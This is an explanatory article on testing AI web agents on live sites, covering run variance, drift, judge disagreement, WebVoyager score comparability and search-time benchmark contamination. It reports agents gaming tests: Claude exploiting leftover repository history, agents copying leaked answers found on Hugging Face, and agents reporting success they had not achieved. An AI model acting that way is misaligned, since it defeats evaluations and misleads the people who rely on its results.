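# Testing AI agents on live websites, markets and people: timestamps, repeated trials and comparability when the world cannot be reset

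## What changes when a test of an AI agent cannot be reset

An AI agent is a language model that acts through surrounding software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a memory and tools, which may include a web browser, an email account or a payment card. It also runs a loop in which the model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next action.

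Researchers and companies run most tests of AI agents in a sandbox, a test environment that the tester owns and can reset to its starting state. In an open-world run, the agent deals with websites, markets or people that the tester does not control. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-world evaluation" more broadly, for long real-world tasks that people judge by reading a few runs closely, including some sandboxed ones. Open-world runs include conditions that sandboxes tend to leave out, such as pages that change, shops that run out of stock, and people who answer late or not at all, but the tester cannot reset the environment.

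Suppose a tester asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday at eight. The agent opens the restaurant's booking page, finds a slot at 8:15, enters a name and phone number, and confirms. This is one trial, a complete attempt by one agent at one task. The tester now wants to run another trial to see whether the success was luck. On a sandboxed copy of the booking site, the tester can restore the database and start again. On the real site, the result also depends on the external state, which is everything outside the agent that affects what happens: the page layout, the free tables, the account, and what the staff remember. The tester cannot reset all of this to how it was before the first trial.

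Other diners have booked slots since the first attempt, and the restaurant may have redesigned its page. The tester cannot undo this drift, meaning change that the agent did not cause.

The agent has also changed the conditions itself by taking the 8:15 table and leaving a phone number that the site may now reject as a duplicate. Earlier trials can affect later ones in a sandbox too, if the tester cleans up badly. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier trials had left in a code repository. The owner of a sandbox can delete that history, but a tester on a live site can't make a restaurant's staff forget an earlier trial.

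If an agent books a table for four during a test, the restaurant holds it for people who will not come. Cancelling frees the table but does not bring back any party the restaurant turned away in the meantime. Payments, submitted applications and emails are even harder to take back. Each trial burdens someone who never agreed to the test, which limits how often a tester can ethically repeat it, even though agents' results vary so much between runs that repeated trials are needed to measure their performance reliably.

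### Agents vary even after a perfect reset

In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 23 real business applications that they ran on their own machines. They locked the software versions and starting data, and restored every application to the same state before each run. In one 28-point task, the agent had to handle a staff grievance across several applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried it three times and earned 0%, 21.4% and 67.9% of the points. In its best run, it could not finish one stage but still completed the later steps.

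In three runs of an expense-claim task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. Qwen was far ahead on the first run and Gemini on the third, so a tester who looked at only one run could have put either model far ahead. The authors chose these cases to make a point. More typically, four models gained roughly 8 points across the whole benchmark when the tester counted the best of three attempts instead of a single one. The reset also covered only the applications, not the providers' servers that ran the models.

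Two runs of the same task can diverge at a single token (a word or a piece of one). A language model writes one token at a time, usually by sampling from likely candidates, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) traced two runs of one model on the same software repair. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one began to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first run then looked inside a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second looked through the whole directory and solved the task. This happened at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always pick its most likely token. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can still make runs diverge at that setting.

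### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's score varies when the same test is repeated. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings into twelve configurations, and ran each one ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks graded by automated tests, for a total of 60,000 trials. The best and worst of a configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs (σ) had a median of 1.5 points.

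From σ one can work out how many runs a fair comparison takes. If each of two agents runs n times, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To keep false alarms to 5%, the tester accepts a difference only when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To catch a real gain of size δ in 80% of experiments, δ has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above that line. Solving for n gives

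n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs per agent. Halving the gain to 1 point quadruples the number of runs needed, to 36.

Those counts assume a run of several hundred tasks, over which random variation partly averages out. Few open-world tests are that large. If a run has 20 pass-or-fail tasks and the agent has an even chance of passing each, σ is about 11 points, and the same formula gives about 490 runs per agent to detect a 2-point gain.

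Over a short period, testing on live websites does not necessarily make results vary much more between runs. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark with up to 2,524 live-web queries per round, repeated its evaluation three times for two models and found standard deviations of at most 1.4 points. *PersonaTrail* attributes this variation mainly to changes on the web, because the models ran at temperature zero. The results of Bjarnason and colleagues cast doubt on this explanation, since an agent at temperature zero varies about as much without the live web.

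The problem persists with newer models. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each on a single machine-learning task. When they compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44% of all possible selections of runs. Telling two such agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

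An average also hides how dependable an agent is, and two further measures bring that out. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent trials has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. To estimate them from m recorded trials of a task with c successes, one counts the possible selections of k trials:

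pass@k = 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. One configuration in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Pass@5 is the relevant number for a programmer who can check five proposed repairs and keep one that works, while pass^5 is closer to what someone needs to know if their agent sends email on their behalf.

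On a live site, both measures depend on how the tester spaces the trials. Suppose a booking site works well in half of all weeks and badly in the other half, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time in good weeks and 30% in bad ones. The average success rate is 60% however the trials are spaced, but the probability that three trials all succeed is 22% if they run in unrelated weeks and 38% if they run in the same week.

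### What drift adds

In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a month of changes on the web affected test scores. Their benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a flat or comparing products, and its grader checks the agent's claims against the live pages that the agent cited. They graded the same finished outputs three times. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days, because prices, listings and availability had changed.

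Three agents repeated the tasks 30 days apart, and their answers were graded promptly each time. Their scores showed no systematic decline, and their ranking did not change. So a month of change made old answers outdated but did not make the tasks harder in general. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 pairwise orderings of the agents stayed the same, and ordinary run-to-run variation could account for many of the reversals. Over longer periods, some tasks stop working altogether, including any that specify a calendar date. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier project, WebCanvas, in which 12% of a sample of web tasks expired within a year.

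The model's performance can also change over time. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score showed no long-term trend, but it rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles. These cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance and spanned 14% of the scale from peak to trough. They suspect server load was the cause but did not observe it. The study used one problem and one older model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tests. Even in those tests, a hundred queries sent in one afternoon would precisely measure performance only for that afternoon.

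A simple model shows what this does to comparisons. Write the score of a run as the agent's long-run average, plus an effect of the week in which it ran, plus run-to-run noise. The week effect has standard deviation σ_e and is the same for all runs in that week; the noise has standard deviation σ and is new each time. The average of k runs in one week then has variance σ_e² + σ²/k. If two agents run in different and unrelated weeks, the variance of the difference between them is

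2σ_e² + 2σ²/k

*Fara-7B* (2025), which introduced a small web-browsing model, averaged three runs on each live-web benchmark. Averaging three runs cuts the noise term to a third, but it does not reduce the week term if all three runs take place in the same week.

This example keeps σ at 1.5 and assumes a σ_e of 4 points, since no study has measured σ_e for a live-web benchmark. The cycles that Tschisgale and Wulff list combine to a standard deviation of about 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, without any change to the websites. A σ_e of 4 is therefore plausible for a volatile task but probably too high for a stable one.

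| How the tester runs the two agents | Standard error of the difference | Smallest gain with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Different weeks, one run each | 6.0 points | 17 points |
| Different weeks, ten runs each | 5.7 points | 16 points |
| Different weeks, ten runs each, one run per week | 1.9 points | 5 points |
| Same week, ten runs each, drift affects both equally | 0.7 points | 2 points |

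Nine extra runs per agent in the same week add almost nothing. Spreading the runs over ten weeks helps a good deal, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) similarly recommends running public coding tests at several times and on several days. Running both agents over the same period helps most, because the week effect appears in both averages and cancels out.

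Drift cancels fully only if it affects both agents equally. If its effects on the two agents have correlation ρ, the week term is 2σ_e²(1 − ρ). Even at ρ = 0.8, the standard error with ten concurrent runs is 2.6 points, about four times the ideal figure.

The correlation can fall short in several ways. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web agents, points out that a method which makes more model calls has more chances to meet a slow page or a server error. Agents also approach the same task differently. In Anthropic's infrastructure tests, some models began a statistics task by installing a large set of software packages, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch, so a tight memory limit stopped only the first group. A redesigned menu on a website would likewise hurt an agent that clicks through menus more than one that uses the search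 box. If the two models come from different providers, heavy load at one provider slows only one agent. Agents running at the same time can also interfere with each other. If both try to book the last table on Friday, one agent's success causes the other's failure.

When two systems cannot be tested at the same time, a tester can still look for signs of drift. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran a larger model a day after a smaller one and found it better by 0.0091 on their accuracy scale. They checked that the first and second halves of the later batch had the same average, and that a small earlier study, in which the runs overlapped in time, showed a similar gain (0.0075). They concluded that a change at the provider was unlikely to explain the difference, but they could not rule it out.

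### What a timestamp has to record

A date at the top of a results page is too little for any of these checks. A usable timestamp ties each trial to the conditions that its date fixed:

- The start and end of the trial with the time zone, and separately the time of grading. In *EverydayBench* the grading date alone moved the score by more than 7 points.
- The region, language and account from which the agent connected, with that account's history. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists location among the factors that confound comparisons between runs, next to time of execution and passing changes on the server.
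- The external state that the task relied on, such as copies of the pages, prices and stock, and any checks against bots that the agent ran into.
- What was already online about the task, including published answers and traces of earlier trials.
- The exact model version, its provider and settings, the version of the scaffold, and the limits on time, money and computing resources. In Anthropic's tests, memory and processor limits alone moved one model's score on a set of command-line tasks by 6 points.

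The model version is the hardest of these to pin down, because the user sees the same name even when the provider changes the model or how it is delivered. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider keeps the model but changes how it delivers it, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheap way to detect such changes. Their program sends a model the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A lasting shift in those probabilities means that something has changed. They tested 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and found 9 likely changes across 14 services at Fireworks and 11 across 71 services at Chutes. The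 method doesn't show whether a change made the model better or worse at anything, and it works only where the provider discloses the probabilities. On one large gateway, 23% of services did. A tester without that access could repeat a few sandboxed tasks on every test day. If those scores change, the cause is the model or its servers, since the sandbox has stayed the same.

### Three questions a tester may have

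How much the missing reset hurts depends on what the tester wants to know.

One success with a complete log is enough to show that an agent can do a task, provided the log records any human help, and later changes to the website don't invalidate that result. A failure is much weaker evidence that the agent can't do the task. After one failed trial, a true success rate as high as 95% is still compatible with the result at the usual 5% level; after ten failures in a row, the limit is about 26%. Even a long run of failures may be due to the test, since according to Anthropic's guide, when a strong model never succeeds in many trials, the usual cause is a broken task.

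Measuring how often an agent succeeds takes repeated trials, and the result applies to the period in which they ran. Seven successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. That range accounts only for chance within the period, not for later changes to the website.

To find out whether one agent is better than another, a tester needs repeated trials of both over the same period, and some reason to think that changes in the environment affected them alike. The number of trials needed also grows quickly when there is only one task. Distinguishing an agent that books a table 80% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time takes about 80 trials of each, or 160 attempts to reserve a table that nobody intends to use.

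## WebVoyager: one set of live-website tasks, scores that cannot be compared

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a web agent of the same name and 643 tasks on 15 live websites, among them Booking.com, ESPN, GitHub and Google Flights. The tasks ask an agent to find information without logging in, such as the price of a two-year protection plan on Amazon. They are easier to repeat than a table booking because, unlike tasks in later benchmarks that place orders, they create no reservations or purchases. Companies soon used the tasks to advertise their own agents, and by early 2025 several reported scores close to 90%. Those scores cannot be compared because the companies had dropped different tasks, changed the dates in different ways and used different judges.

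WebVoyager scores are hard to compare partly because only 22.3% of the tasks in the original study had a stable list of correct answers. The rest depend on changing information, such as flight prices, or have too many acceptable answers to list. Someone therefore has to judge from the screenshots of each run whether the agent succeeded. The original study used people for this and also tried language models as automatic judges.

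The choice of judge changed the results even then. According to human judges, the agent solved 59.1% of tasks when it could see screenshots and 40.1% when it had only text, a gap of 19 points. When GPT-4V judged, the figures were 57.1% and 44.3%, a gap of 13 points. He and colleagues also built versions of the agent on GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, then had each model judge all the runs. Each model ranked the agent built on it first. The websites did not cause this disagreement, since all three models judged the same recorded runs.

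### The published scores

In March 2026, researchers at Emergence AI published an audit of the benchmark and a repaired version of it, *Emergence WebVoyager*. Two people independently checked each of the 643 tasks. The audit also collected the scores that developers had published and whatever they had disclosed about their methods:

| Agent | Tasks counted | Judge | Location | CAPTCHAs and rate limits | Score |
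|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 643 | people and a model | not stated | not stated | 57% |
| Wilbur | 643 | model, 1 screenshot | not stated | count as failures | 53% |
| Agent-E | 643 | people | India | count as failures | 73.2% |
| Agent-E with self-checking | 643 | people | India | count as failures | 81.2% |
| Runner H | not stated | model, 5 screenshots | USA | not stated | 67% |
| Browser Use | 588 | model, people recheck failures | not stated | not stated | 89% |
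| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | model | not stated | not stated | 85.8% |
| Convergence | 640 | model, people recheck everything | not stated | not stated | 82% |
| Project Mariner | some dropped, number not stated | people, 3 per task | not stated | not stated | 83.5% |
| Project Mariner with tree search | some dropped, number not stated | people, 3 per task | not stated | not stated | 90.5% |
| OpenAI Operator | some dropped, number not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | 87% |

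More than 75 of the tasks contain a fixed date, such as a hotel stay in January 2024, and testers move these dates once they have passed. Agent-E's developers added eight months to each date, but many others did not say how they handled them. The new date affects a task's difficulty because on many booking sites an agent has to click through the calendar month by month.

Other tasks depend on the hour. One is to find locksmiths in Texas City that are open now but not around the clock, and the answer at noon differs from the answer at midnight. Pages also vary with the visitor's location. ESPN shows or hides whole sports on its home page, Amazon changes its language, and sites in the European Union may put a cookie notice in front of the page.

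Some sites also show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out, which may cause an agent to fail even if it navigates well. The Wilbur and Agent-E teams counted such cases as failures, and most other teams did not report them. He and colleagues left out sites that needed a CAPTCHA, and told their agent to look for the information elsewhere if one appeared. The agent could do this because the tasks don't require it to stay on the starting site. An agent stuck on a recipe site can use a search engine instead, which may make a hard task easy.

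### What to do with dropped tasks

Browser Use dropped 55 tasks that it considered impossible and reported 89% on the remaining 588, or about 523 successes. If the 55 dropped tasks count as failures, the score is 523 out of 643, or 81%. (The company's own report, by its co-founder Gregor Zunic, gives 89.1% of 586 tasks, which makes almost no difference.)

The lower figure is unfair if the tasks really were impossible. Zunic mentions tasks about Apple products for which Apple shows no price, and no agent can find a price that is not there. But the higher figure is too generous if the tasks were only hard, and *Emergence WebVoyager* found that many of them were. If u of the 55 tasks were truly impossible, and the agent would have solved s of the others, the score should have been

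(523 + s) / (643 − u)

This gives 89% with u = 55, and 81% with u and s both zero. If 27 tasks were impossible and the agent would have failed the other 28, the score is 85%. The value of u is hard to determine years later because the pages have changed.

The same arithmetic removes most of the differences between some of the published scores. Convergence's 82% of 640 tasks comes to about 525 successes. Steel.dev's *WebVoyager* leaderboard, which still lists such scores side by side, lists an agent called Kura at 87.0% on 602 tasks, or about 524 successes. Browser Use, Kura and Convergence published scores of 89%, 87% and 82%, but each solved between 522 and 525 tasks. The 7-point gap between Browser Use and Convergence therefore comes from the number of tasks each counted. The similar totals don't show that the agents are equally good, because their judges differed and each company dropped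 different tasks.

Rewording a task can matter as much as dropping it and is harder to notice. Skyvern dropped only 8 tasks, but it also changed a task that asked for a five-star cookie recipe to accept 4.5 stars. This can make the task easier, because an agent may have to go through several pages of results to find a perfect rating. The audit recommends that when a task becomes impossible, the maintainers remove it for everyone and recalculate all earlier scores. That works only if developers publish their result for each task, not just the total.

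The judging can also inflate a score. At Browser Use, a model labelled each run as a success, a failure or unknown, and people then rechecked the runs that it had not labelled as successes. Suppose an agent solves 70 tasks out of 100, and the model is wrong about one run in ten. The model passes 63 of the real successes and 3 of the real failures, for a score of 66. People who recheck only the rejected runs find the 7 missed successes but not the 3 false ones, so the score rises to 73, above the true 70.

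### How Emergence repaired the tasks

One of the original tasks asks for a hotel in Bali with free WiFi and air conditioning from January 1 to January 4, 2024. The repaired version names Booking.com, and an agent that finds a hotel on any other website fails. It also replaces the fixed dates: just before the test, a script sets the arrival to 20 days after the current date and the departure to 24 days after the current date. Questions about what is open "now" give a clock time instead. Tasks that said "book" but meant "find" now say "find".

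The tester then runs the task, preferably from a US IP address, and records a video, the time taken and the final answer. A person may step in only to clear a CAPTCHA on a site that the task needs. The tester may repeat a run only if something outside the agent clearly caused the failure, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a website outage. If the agent reasons badly, clicks the wrong thing or crashes because of a bug in its own software, the failure counts. Two people grade every run against written criteria, and they agreed in 95.9% of cases.

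These rules remove much of the arbitrary variation, but some remains. A date 20 days ahead falls in the next month for about two starting dates in three, so the agent needs an extra click in the calendar on some test days but not others. The season, prices and number of available rooms also vary. Testers must still judge what "clearly" caused a failure before they retry a task, and because they never repeat a success, leniency can only raise the score. Finally, when testers clear CAPTCHAs by hand, a user who leaves the agent to work alone would see more failures than the score suggests.

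### Operator's two scores

OpenAI's web agent Operator scored 68.6% on the repaired benchmark of 535 tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original. With 535 tasks, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so chance does not explain a difference of more than 18 points. Operator solved every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com.

Harder tasks explain part of it. Emergence removed tasks that needed no real browsing, such as looking up the world record for the 100 metres, which had made up about 15% of the original set. About 10% of the new set needs deeper reasoning or more steps. If Operator solved 87% of the original tasks, including all the easy ones, it solved about 85% of the others. Even if it then failed all the harder new tasks, its score would fall only to about 76%. Something else must account for the remaining 7 or 8 points of the drop.

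Several differences between the two tests could explain the 18-point gap. Operator could no longer switch to another website, the dates were different, and people graded the runs by stricter written rules. The Bali task also changed slightly, from a three-night stay to four nights. OpenAI did not say which tasks it had dropped or who judged the runs, and it may have changed Operator between the two tests. To separate these causes, someone would have to run one version of Operator on both sets of tasks over the same period, with the same judges. Nobody has done so, so the gap does not measure how much OpenAI overstated its result.

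Emergence AI also has an interest in the matter because it makes web agents, including Agent-E, which three of the audit's five authors worked on. In the table above, Agent-E is among the few agents with a full set of tasks and a stated location. The audit may well be right about that, and Emergence has published its tasks and grading tool for others to use. But Emergence tested only a competitor's product on the new benchmark.

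### Online-Mind2Web and the automatic judges

A university team had found a similar drop a year earlier. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge every run of six agents. Operator solved 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 solved 56.3%, and the other four solved between 28% and 31%. Browser Use (30.0%) and Agent-E (28.0%) did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Agents' WebVoyager scores had risen a lot in the year after SeeAct came out, but most of the agents tested did not show the same progress on the new tasks.

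One reason is that many WebVoyager tasks are easy. Xue and colleagues wrote a minimal agent that types a query into Google, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

The test conditions also differed. The agents on Online-Mind2Web were told not to use Google, and SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E had to stop after 25 steps. Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it solved. At that rate, a task that takes a person 11 steps would take 29, so an agent that explores as much as Operator could not have finished the hardest quarter of the tasks within the limit. Operator runs only in a remote browser that OpenAI provides, so the region a website detects may not depend on the tester's own internet address.

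Xue and colleagues then compared automatic judges with the human ones. WebVoyager's judging method agreed with people 85.3% of the time in the original study but only 73.9% of the time here, with GPT-4o as the judge. It often accepted an agent's final message as true when the agent had not done what it reported. The team's own method, WebJudge, ignores that message. A model lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, then uses those screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. With the model o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time.

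A judge can agree with people on most runs and still give a score that is far off. The share of runs on which they disagree is the sum of false successes and false failures, while the error in the score is the difference between them. With GPT-4o, WebJudge agreed with people on 81.8% of Operator's 300 tasks but gave a score of 71.8%, which was 10.5 points too high. This implies about 43 false successes and 12 false failures. With o4-mini, agreement was only slightly higher, at 83.7%, but the roughly 20 false successes and 29 false failures nearly cancelled out, giving a score of 58.3%. The two judges were about equally accurate, yet their scores for the same runs differed by 13.5 points.

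Later results on Online-Mind2Web are just as hard to compare. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 22 combinations of agent software and model on it, some with models newer than Operator's, and the best reached 42.3%, well below Operator's score from six months earlier. Browser Use has since reported only a few failures on the full set of 300 tasks. It blames them on unavailable sites, ambiguous instructions and websites that have changed, and it is asking for harder benchmarks. The set may be nearly too easy for the best current agents, but the scores between 30% and this level came from several different judges, step limits and versions of the web.

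### How fast tasks expire

The 12% yearly loss mentioned earlier comes from *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024), which sampled 780 tasks from Mind2Web, the collection from which WebVoyager also drew some of its tasks. A year after Mind2Web's release, 96 of the sampled tasks no longer worked on the live sites. The sample excluded every task that mentioned a date or time, so the figure covers only changes to the websites themselves and is too low for a benchmark with dated tasks, like WebVoyager.

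Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from the same collection in 2025 and rejected 47%. A steady loss of 12% a year would give only about 23% after two years, but the difference doesn't show that the web is changing faster than before. Their sample included tasks tied to specific dates, and they also rejected tasks that were still possible but whose recorded route to the answer had become outdated.

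Pan and colleagues try to keep their tasks usable through maintenance. For each task they recorded the steps that any successful route must include, mostly as web addresses, which are less likely than button positions to change when a page is redesigned. Software regularly replays the recorded routes and reports any that break, and a person repairs them. In three months the team repaired 18 tasks, each with about half the human work of writing a new one. Online-Mind2Web's maintainers plan to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. Both methods keep a benchmark usable, but scores from different years may refer to different tasks under the same name.

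Testing on saved web pages can rank models differently from testing on live sites. Mind2Web uses saved pages, and a model trained on them predicted 44.3% of single steps correctly, against 28.4% for GPT-4. A year later, Pan and colleagues found the reverse order on the live sites, where the trained model reached 25.5% of the required steps and GPT-4 reached 41.1%. The live comparison used only 40 tasks, and the two measures differ because tests on saved pages penalise an agent for taking a different but valid route.

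### Repeated runs by one team

Despite all these sources of variation, the three repeated rounds in *PersonaTrail* look stable. The standard deviation was at most 1.4 points, so the best and worst of three rounds were no more than about 3 points apart. This spread was small enough to support the study's main comparison, because its own method led the others by at least 8.2 points in the settings it repeated.

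The stability comes partly from checking the tasks before each round. The team's software replays the recorded routes for every task. If fewer than three replays reach their final page, a language model that has been given the answer tries to get there another way. Tasks that fail both checks are given a new target or dropped, and the team plans to publish dated versions of the benchmark with a list of the dropped tasks. Having more tasks also helps. Pan and colleagues also ran their agents three times on live sites, but with only 104 tasks, and found standard deviations of 1.1 to 4.0 points.

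The same team ran all three rounds with the same software, judge and rules for dropping tasks, so the repeats leave out most of what makes published WebVoyager scores differ. *PersonaTrail* gives no dates for the rounds. If they ran within a few days of each other, the spread between them does not include the week effect described earlier. A redesign of a major website a month later could move the score by far more than 1.4 points. The repeats do suggest that ordinary day-to-day noise on live websites is too small to explain differences as large as Operator's 18 points, at least in a benchmark with many tasks.

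### Change over time as a controlled variable

A tester could measure how a redesign affects an agent by running the same task on a website before and after the change, but on the live web the old version is gone. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, instead built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, and gave each six designs modelled on archived pages from successive periods of the web. In the first design, the search box may sit at the bottom of the page and long articles have no table of contents. The fifth resembles a modern commercial site, with pop-up advertisements and icons in place of labels. The sixth is minimal.

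The articles, products and tasks are the same in all six designs. The 231 tasks make 1,386 combinations of task and design, and fixed rules check the answers with almost no help from a language model. If an agent does better on one design than on another, the design is the cause, apart from random variation between runs, which averaging three runs reduced.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with each design. The "text outline" is a list of the elements on the page, and "marked screenshots" are images with a number on every button and link.

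| Model and input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, page code | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, marked screenshots | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B, marked screenshots | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-3 4B, text outline, no extra training | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, text outline, trained on design 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
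| Qwen-3 4B, text outline, trained on designs 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

People solved 97.1% of the tasks on every design. The same Qwen model's score varied by about 7 points between designs when it read the page code and by almost 19 when it worked from marked screenshots. Ishmam and Marino think this is because the look of websites has changed much more than the code underneath.

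The two rows for marked screenshots are the most troubling for anyone comparing agents on live sites. Gemma beats Qwen on the three older designs and loses to it on the three newer ones. Running both agents in the same week was the best protection against drift in the earlier calculation, but it would not have revealed this reversal. The comparison would have been fair for that week's design, but repeating it after a redesign would have given the opposite result.

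Training on a single design makes an agent more sensitive to redesigns. The small Qwen model trained on the first design scored one point higher than the untrained model on that design, but 9 points lower on the fifth. After training on the first five designs, it scored 29.7% on the sixth, compared with 23.0% without training. A company that tunes its agent on today's websites may therefore report a score that falls after the next redesigns, even if the agent doesn't change.

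Ishmam and Marino tested small open models, whose success rates were low to begin with, and stronger agents may cope better with a change of design. Their six designs also span decades, while a benchmark on live sites usually faces only a few months or years of change. Because the content never changes, the method can't show what happens when a shop runs out of stock or a site adds a new check against bots. *WebForge* covers some other disturbances by generating self-contained websites with pop-ups, cookie notices and slow loading. Its tasks stay the same from year to year, but it includes only disturbances that its designers thought of in advance.

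## BrowseComp: a test whose answers appear on the web it searches

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions that an agent must answer by searching the open web. A typical question describes a school through obscure details, such as a three-day event it held in 2002, and asks for its name. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions and checked that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's research agent could not solve them. In a trial for *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a later benchmark, human searchers solved only 30% of the BrowseComp questions, even though they had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

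BrowseComp's answers are short and don't change, so they are much easier to grade than WebVoyager's. Site redesigns also matter less, because an agent may reach the answer by any route. But once a test with fixed answers is public, researchers quote its questions in papers, and other people upload copies of the dataset and discuss the solutions on forums. An agent that searches for the clues in a question may then find the question itself, with the answer next to it. Unlike the older problem of a model learning test answers during training, this search-time contamination happens during the test.

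### How a score can rise while the agent stays the same

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and an agent solves 600 of them in March. People then post some of the questions online with their answers, and in September the same agent finds the answers to 100 of them. It would have solved 60 of those anyway, so the leaks add 40 correct answers and raise the score from 60% to 64%.

More generally, if an agent solves a share p of the questions without help and finds leaked answers to a share q, its score rises by

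q(1 − p)

This assumes that the agent always uses a leaked answer and that leaks are equally common for easy and hard questions.

Now suppose a newer agent scores 66% in September, 6 points above the older agent's score from March. Rerunning the older agent in September gives 64%, so 4 of those 6 points came from changes on the web.

The other 2 points may not reflect greater ability either. If the newer agent searches more persistently and finds leaked answers to 150 questions, it reaches 66% even if it would solve only 60% without them. To detect this, the tester has to run both agents with the leaked pages removed, and in this example both would score 60%.

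### How often agents find the answers

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on three sets of questions. They recorded the address of every page the agents retrieved, and flagged a question if one of the addresses was on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and contained the name of the test. They flagged about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, about 1% in SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and 2 to 4% in GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the test, and gave that instead.

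On Humanity's Last Exam, two of the agents scored 10 to 20 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were flagged, this changes the total score by half a point at most. The true effect of leaks may be larger, because the check missed any copies on other sites.

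*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for leaks on any site, using six sets of medical questions. The researchers ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose full logs they could read, and had a language model check whether the retrieved pages contained the answer. The agent retrieved the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions from 2022, and to about 1% of those in MedXpertQA, from 2025. Age may explain the difference, since older tests have had more time to spread, but exam questions are also more likely to end up on websites for students.

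Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on a subset of Humanity's Last Exam. The 4% appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those for which no link to a benchmark came up (20.8%). But the agent retrieved an actual answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, and those 3 can account for at most 2 points of the difference. The rest may be due to differences between the questions.

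Frequent leaks don't always have much effect on a score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks had little room to raise its score.

Some agents search for the test itself. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used a language model to read agents' logs and identified eight cases in which an agent working on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, had found the official answer in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. An agent that searches for a benchmark by name has presumably recognised that it is being tested.

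### Anthropic's corrected BrowseComp scores

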